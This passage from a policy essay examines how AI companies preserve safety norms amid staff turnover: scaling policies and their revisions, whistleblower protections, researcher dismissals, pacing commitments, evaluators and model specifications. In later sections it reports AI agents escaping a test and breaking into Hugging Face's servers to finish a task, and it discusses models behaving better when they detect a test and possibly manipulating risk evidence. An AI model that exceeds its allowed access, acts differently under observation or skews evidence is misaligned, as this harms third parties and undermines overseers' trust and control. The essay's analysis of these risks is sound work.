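Google DeepMind's losses show that knowledge can scatter even when no team is formally closed. The AlphaFold2 paper, which described a system for predicting protein shapes, named 29 authors, and Nolan reports that 13 of them have left the company. In August 2026 the company also lost its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had been at Google for 27 years, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control. None of these people worked mainly on safety, but newcomers copy respected colleagues, and a company that loses its most respected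 people can no longer count on their example.

### Do departures drain norms or spread them?

The founding of Anthropic is the strongest evidence that people carry their norms with them. Seven OpenAI employees left to start it in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former staff say the seven left mainly because they believed OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, though some add that personal conflicts contributed. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees were already worried about AI.

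Later events also support the other reading, that departures weaken safety norms at the company people leave. Carroll and Harrison's simulations suggest that turnover weakens a norm when those who care most about it resign first, and such resignations seem to have happened at OpenAI in 2021 and again in 2024. SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) lists Anthropic's commitment to safety as one of several attractions, along with autonomy and a popular product.

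That makes the flow weak evidence about norms in particular. SignalFire expected some of the imbalance, because Anthropic was the exciting new startup and DeepMind a large company with many long-serving staff. Pay matters too. Of the technical staff who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 21% to Meta, which offered very high pay and has no comparable reputation for caution.

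Researchers who change employers because of safety can concentrate the norm in one company without changing the number of people who hold it. Whether this makes the public safer depends on how AI goes wrong. If one careless company could cause a disaster for everyone, the situation resembles Weber's minimum-effort game, in which the lowest effort determines the result. Gathering careful people in one company would then make matters worse, because it lowers the standard at the companies they left. If instead the most careful company can show its rivals a safe and profitable way to work, gathering them may help. Anthropic's spokesperson described this second hope to Nolan as "a race to the top on safety".

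Critics answer that founding another company added a competitor, which increased the pressure on everyone to hurry. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company "most likely" to cause a catastrophe. This is hearsay about an unspecified group, but it shows that some people who once saw the company as an ally no longer do.

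The norm that Anthropic's founders brought also seems harder to pass on than it was to import. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. All five spoke anonymously, and people who leave a company are often disappointed with it, but the company's growth makes their account plausible. Anthropic began by selecting people who already held the norm, but it is now too large to rely on that and has to persuade recruits to adopt it. All the safety specialists in McAleese's estimate would fill only about a quarter of the posts it has added since 2024.

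Amodei appears to share the worry. In *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, Axios cites a source who said he had expressed concern about new recruits coming for the money instead of the mission. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts the company's staff costs at more than $100,000 per person per month, with most of the past year's increase coming from shares instead of cash. An employee who thinks a release is reckless may have to give up a great deal of money to resign over it. The physicists who refused money from the Strategic Defense Initiative rarely faced a comparable loss.

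The financial risk of acting on a safety norm also varies between cohorts. Kedrosky notes that early employees may hold shares they received cheaply, while recent ones received theirs at much higher prices. A veteran who has already sold some shares can afford a conflict with management, whereas a newcomer may still be waiting to receive any. So even if both groups hold the norm equally strongly, those most able to act on it are a shrinking minority.

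Researchers sometimes return to companies they have left. Lilian Weng, who had led OpenAI's safety systems team, left in 2024 and helped to found Thinking Machines Lab. Axios describes reports in 2026 that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. Protesters outside Anthropic's offices wanted to ban this kind of work that November. She may bring a safety specialist's habits to it, but it is equally possible that people who move between safety and other work stop seeing much difference between the two. A list of job changes can't show which is happening.

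Axios calls frontier AI a single, tightly connected ecosystem. Norms could spread quickly through such a small field, including norms that work against safety. In 2025 DeepMind introduced stricter review of its papers, with a six-month embargo on some of them, mainly to stop competitors from benefiting. Zeki's researchers think this put off people who wanted to publish. Newcomers there learn that colleagues routinely withhold results for commercial reasons, so they may find it harder to recognise, or believe in, a decision to withhold a result because it is dangerous.

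### What happens to apprenticeship

All of this assumes that companies keep hiring beginners. According to SignalFire's 2026 report, entry-level hiring has fallen since 2019 by about 65% at twelve large technology companies and by about 76% at early-stage startups. Total hiring at the large companies fell much less, by 25%, and engineering hiring by only 11%. New engineers used to spend their first 12 to 18 months on routine coding, testing and debugging under a mentor, and companies have automated many of these tasks.

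SignalFire's figures don't prove that AI caused the fall. Companies hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, and the resulting layoffs left plenty of experienced candidates. SignalFire also invests in startups and may like the idea that a small senior team can do everything. Its figures on beginners don't cover the frontier AI companies separately, but these companies use AI at least as heavily as others. *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* (Kelly, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers now use about $600 of AI processing each a day, with some using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, which would pay for a junior assistant in many places.

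If automation leads a company to hire fewer beginners, it has fewer people to teach its norms to, so in the short run automation could help preserve those norms. The company would also have fewer staff who have seen a dangerous result only as a number in someone else's report. The danger comes later, when the experienced staff leave. SignalFire warns of a shortage of leaders in five to ten years.

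Junior researchers also learned norms, as well as technique, from routine work. Someone running a model's safety tests by hand would sometimes be tempted to skip one, and a senior colleague might notice and object. That correction doesn't happen if an AI system runs the tests and the junior researcher reads a summary. Weapons designers lost a similar apprenticeship when US nuclear testing ended in 1992, and Livermore replaced it only because the government paid for lasers and supercomputers they could learn on.

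SignalFire suggests replacing the old arrangement with one in which beginners manage and check the work of AI systems, and senior engineers review the difficult decisions with them. This might teach safety norms better, because deciding whether to trust a result is closer to the judgment a safety norm requires than writing routine code is. But senior people would have to set aside time for it, and the same report shows that each manager already has more engineers to look after.

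Young mathematicians have begun to doubt their career prospects. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October, so the share might be higher now. The survey measured expectations, not departures, and worried people may have been more likely to respond.

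Mathematicians rarely have dangerous experiments to postpone, but the effect on motivation could carry over to AI research. People follow burdensome norms partly because they expect to spend decades among colleagues who will remember how they behaved. Axios found that some AI researchers also think they have less and less time, in their case to earn high pay before AI systems can do more of their work. A researcher who expects to stay in the field for only three more years has less reason to protect their reputation, and a supervisor has less reason to spend those years teaching them.

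## AI companies: written safety policies, internal dissent and outside checks

When most of a company's staff are new and its senior people have little time to teach them, the company can't rely on apprenticeship to pass on its safety norms. It can instead write them down, protect employees who object when it breaks them, and let outsiders check its work. Such arrangements can outlast the people who made them, as the rules for recombinant DNA did. But NIH could withhold funding from anyone who ignored those rules, whereas AI companies wrote most of their own rules and usually judge for themselves whether they have followed them.

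### From threshold to test to response

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, helped develop the idea of a safety framework, and Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

A framework links a dangerous ability to a test for it and a response. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns chemical and biological weapons that people already know how to make. A model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make and use such a weapon. To test for this, researchers might ask one group of volunteers to plan the work with the model's help and another with only the internet, then have experts compare the plans.

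If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic applies a set of protections called ASL-3. Separate programs screen requests and answers, and the company pays outsiders who find ways past them. It also guards the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any screening. Anthropic first used these protections in May 2025, when it couldn't rule out that a new model had crossed the threshold.

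The threshold for automated AI research is much harder to apply. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the speed of progress. For example, if a normal year's improvements were equivalent to using 9 times as much computing power, a year at double speed would be equivalent to 81 times as much. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it added that the threshold isn't crossed if AI merely stops progress from slowing down. A newcomer could learn to run the weapons test from good instructions, but would need someone experienced to teach them how to judge why progress has sped up.

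These policies do sometimes take effect. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy shortly before it sold shares to the public. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, still condemned the company for racing towards AI that can improve itself.

### What the companies tightened and loosened

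Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in under three years. The main changes went in both directions:

| Date | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; more internal criticism and outside advice | Full testing every six months instead of every three; fewer fixed test methods |
| March 2025 | New threshold for helping states' weapons programmes | No duty to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
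| May 2025 | | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Regular public reports on risk; public safety goals | No unconditional promise to hold models back until safeguards are adequate |
| April 2026 | Trustees can demand outside review and must approve the reviewers | |
| July 2026 | Company must disclose in general terms what it removes from public reports | Full reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

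Eight days before it first had to meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic dropped the requirement to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that few employees could do so and that most of the danger came from the many people who might misuse one. That may be right, but when a company changes a rule just before it applies, staff learn that requirements can change as a deadline approaches.

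The most important change came in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and declines to commit to the industry-wide standards if others don't. Its reason is that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, which is the same problem that made Weber's large groups fail.

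Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It does not promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, although it may choose to. NIH relaxed its rules for biologists largely because the danger had turned out to be smaller than people feared, whereas Anthropic changed its central promise because of competition, without concluding that the danger had shrunk.

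In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Oxford research group GovAI argues that it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI welcomes the new risk reports but notes that they rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report, and it fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. An honest policy is surely more useful to outsiders than an empty one, but its effect on staff is less clear. The tenure formula, applied to the company's growth, implies that about half of Anthropic's staff at the end of September 2026 had joined since the February rewrite. They never worked under the old promise and know of it only if they read the changelog or ask a colleague.

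Anthropic gave "the company's ongoing growth" as one reason for its July restriction on who could read the full risk reports. Two hundred people are under 4% of its staff, but more than twice as many as worked there in early 2023. Regular staff still get a version with very little removed.

Some goals in the policy are easier to track. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a method for finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters that worked at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do this. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. A dated public goal gives new staff something definite to finish even if the person who proposed it has left, but the company says these goals are not binding commitments, and it can change them.

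OpenAI's framework has changed in similar ways. The original version, from December 2023, covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it formally tracks and allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm the competitor's release, announce the change, and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The same revision added AI self-improvement to the tracked risks and called for research on models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a risk close to the persuasion category OpenAI had dropped.

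At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the safety policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, a group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a committee of the board can overrule them. Neither company needs an outsider's consent. Since January 2026, however, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it, though they can still weaken their policies.

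### Objecting and its consequences

From a framework, employees learn what their company officially expects. They learn how much it cares from what happens to colleagues who object.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost his family about 85% of its wealth. After Vox published the terms, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares and released most former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his shares. His refusal is still one of the clearest cases in AI of someone following a norm despite expecting a personal sacrifice, and the size of that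 sacrifice helps explain why few colleagues did the same.

He later told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes the earlier dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, which served as a warning to staff. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a document on safety planning that he had checked for sensitive material and sent to three outside researchers for comment.

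In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the 13 were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers of AI involve nothing illegal. They asked companies not to stop anyone from criticising them over risks, to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who reveal confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

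The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee can be wrong about a danger or reveal something that helps a thief or a foreign government. But a company that alone decides what is confidential can suppress a warning that embarrasses it.

Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had restricted criticism, and that October it added the letter's first request to its policy. Under the current version, staff can also report breaches anonymously to more than one recipient, and the board is told about the reports every quarter. Anthropic now also publishes its rules against retaliation. In this case, people who had left or were about to leave persuaded a rival company to adopt a norm that later employees inherited.

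By 2026, many more employees were willing to sign a public statement. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, who had both led safety work at OpenAI, contributed comments published with it. If all the signatories had worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, they would have made up about one in seven of the two companies' staff. But they were asking governments to act, not accusing their employers of anything, so signing was much safer than it had been for the 13. Unlike the physicists who refused money for missile defence, they did not promise to give anything up.

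In September, the researcher Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. Coxon claimed that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). According to *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026), Coxon's resignation letter got more than 100 million views within days and helped unite three senators with very different views on AI behind one bill. A newcomer at Anthropic could see that a respected person had backed a critic. But because the critic had already left, the newcomer may conclude that people who disagree this strongly should resign.

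### What the law protects

SB 53 bars frontier AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it what they are doing about the report.

However, SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who notices something alarming while working on another part of the model may have to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law, which mainly concerns illegal acts. SB 53 also protects reports only to certain people, mainly the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem. It doesn't protect reports to journalists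 or private evaluators such as METR.

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects more kinds of people but fewer kinds of warning. It covers contractors, trainees, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. An employer that dismisses someone who has made a report must show that it had another reason. In some circumstances, such as imminent danger to the public, the directive also protects people who go to the press. Since August 2026 it has covered reports that a company has broken the EU's AI Act. It may not cover warnings about dangers that breach no EU rule, and most employees of the leading companies work in the United States or Britain, where it doesn't apply.

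Few newcomers will read either law. The laws are more likely to influence them through the reporting channel they hear about in their first week, if they believe that colleagues who used it were not harmed.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Many OpenAI employees probably changed their minds on that point in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisory groups, and the company replied the next day.

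OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a breach of trust. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and said it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust.

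The researchers deny mishandling sensitive information. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, but was given no further details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR after some of its AI agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the letter, Balesni works with other companies on how to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems, and takes care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

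OpenAI hasn't published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to brief an outside evaluator can break a confidentiality rule in good faith. A company also has good reason to protect some information, because details of how its agents broke into a server might help others do the same. But the more a company relies on outside checks, the more carefully it has to explain what employees may tell evaluators.

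The three wrote that the company's communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal at OpenAI the week before. Nobody has measured this, and the three have an interest in claiming it, but it is plausible even if OpenAI was entirely justified. When UCLA's safety inspectors failed to follow up on missing lab coats, staff could reasonably conclude that the rule didn't matter. OpenAI's employees saw a severe punishment without learning exactly what the three had done wrong, so the safest response for a junior researcher is to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that effect by asking an independent reviewer to examine the case and publish what the rule was and how the three had broken it, leaving out sensitive details.

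### Restraint from the top

Dissent is less necessary when a company's leaders hold back on their own initiative. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Two months later, Amodei announced what Anthropic itself would do in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

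Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and its alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei as saying the company will adopt this wait "as an experiment".

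The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group where Kokotajlo now works, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effects. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the next model can start from better methods and make up most of the lost time.

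The 14-day wait would have more effect because it applies to every new model. If Anthropic kept it up while AI took over AI research, the median delay in the project's model would be about two weeks for the full automation of that research and four weeks for the automation of nearly all office work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the project's model separately and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 37 days is about a tenth of a year.

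Häggström compares the world to a driver in thick fog near a cliff, and Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. But the forecasts measure only part of what the company wanted from the training delay. The delay could be worthwhile if it leads to much better protection against theft, even though dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. The company also gave up more than the forecasts suggest. Amodei points out that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company with a three-month lead would lose half of it in six weeks. A reply to StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to safety work.

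Even Lifland, who wants a much longer slowdown, thinks the 14-day wait is useful practice. Staff who have delayed a project once know how to do it again, and they have seen their employer accept a loss for the sake of safety. Staff who join later will have to be taught this. If Anthropic keeps growing at its recent pace, only about a third of its staff in December 2027 will have been there during the delay.

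### Would a successor have to keep these promises?

The announcement does not oblige Amodei's successor to continue the 14-day wait. Amodei hopes to formalise the new measures over time, but version 3.4 of the company's policy, from July, was still current two days after he published the essay. California's duty to publish and justify changes applies to the company's formal framework, so a later chief executive could probably end the experiment without explaining why. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also preparing proposals, which would not themselves bind the company, for government policy on the speed of AI development.

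Writing the wait into the framework would help, because the board would have to approve any change and consult the trust. But the board could still change the promise. Anthropic's board approved the February rewrite through a similar procedure, and future directors may have different reasons for joining. The company has also had public shareholders since November, and they may press for faster releases.

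Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that even sincere company leaders should make these decisions. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and argues that regulation determines which uses of a technology are profitable. Amodei agrees that voluntary restraint isn't enough and proposes legislation, including a 60-to-90-day wait for every frontier company. No authority has yet adopted the AI companies' promises the way NIH adopted the biologists' promises.

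### Outside bodies and their powers

An outside body can keep a record of what a company promised and apply one standard to several companies. Its influence depends on how it gets information and what it can do if it disagrees with a company.

| Body | How it gets access | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| METR and other private evaluators | The company invites them | Test models and publish findings, subject to confidentiality |
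| British and American government institutes | Founded to work by agreement with companies | Test and advise; neither began with the power to block a release |
| California's attorney general | By law | Seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 |
| European Commission | By law | Demand information, test models, order restrictions or withdrawal, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
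| Frontier Model Forum, an industry association | Companies join | Share information on dangers and good practice |

California's maximum penalty for one violation is about what Anthropic spends on ten employees in a month. The European Commission can impose much larger penalties under the AI Act, whose rules on general-purpose models it gained the power to enforce in August 2026. But it does not enforce the companies' own promises, so it influences norms such as Anthropic's 14-day wait only indirectly.

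Private evaluators can often see more than regulators. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident within about two months. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, and Amodei wants the law to require them at every frontier company. They could do for a company what biosafety officers do for a university, but they can only report what they find, whereas a biosafety committee can refuse to approve an experiment. They also need employees who are willing to talk to them, so the dispute over Korbak's conversations with METR matters beyond OpenAI.

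Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers of its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company, and allows them to publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. A separate annual review checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were wise.

Amodei describes a less formal channel between companies. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants praised, giving its rivals a false impression. The method also works only for practices that applicants can see, and only while the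 companies are competing hard for staff.

Some leaders of these companies now want governments to have the final decision. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) reported the company's request in June, and Amodei repeated it in November. Lifland supports this but expects bitter disagreements over individual models, because methods for assessing their risks are still immature. Virologists have had similar disputes over experiments, and American rules for those experiments changed repeatedly as a result. A regulator can keep a norm in force after the people who wrote it leave, but a new government can replace it.

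### Norms written for AI models

AI systems now do much of the research at these companies, so some safety norms have to reach the models as well as the people. Anthropic publishes a document it calls a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes its Model Spec. Both documents set out whose instructions a model should follow, what it should refuse, and why it shouldn't undermine people's ability to monitor and correct it. The companies train their models to follow these documents, partly by rewarding answers that fit them.

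A junior researcher picks up norms from one supervisor and a few colleagues, who may set a poor example. A company can teach norms to every copy of a model at once. It can also reuse the document for the next model, and the wording won't shrink with each retelling as the stories in Bartlett's experiments did. However, a mistake in training also affects every copy, and the company can rewrite the document whenever it likes.

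Training also has to replace the social approval and disapproval that lead people to follow norms. A junior colleague cares about references and friendships, and may one day refuse an order or warn the public. A model has no career to protect, and its training rewards both respecting limits and finishing tasks. These aims can conflict, as a deadline can conflict with a safety procedure.

Judged by the tests used for people, models can usually state a norm and follow it fairly well in ordinary work. They are less reliable when following a norm would keep them from completing a task. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get information they needed for an assigned task. One incident doesn't establish how often models fail, but a rare failure matters more when thousands of copies are working at once.

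Measuring reliability is difficult because a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rates it "very unlikely" that its models have severe undetected misalignment across all situations. One limit it lists for this analysis is that the models may notice tests more often than it believes. Misaligned behaviour that appears only in particular situations is harder to find. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Under Anthropic's policy, once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, the company should consider whether they have manipulated the evidence.

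A trainee in a level 4 laboratory may also be more careful when a mentor is watching. But the mentor has known many trainees and can judge fairly well from a few months' work how this one will behave alone. Evaluators have much less experience with AI models, and by the time they have learned how a model tends to behave, the company has usually trained the next one.
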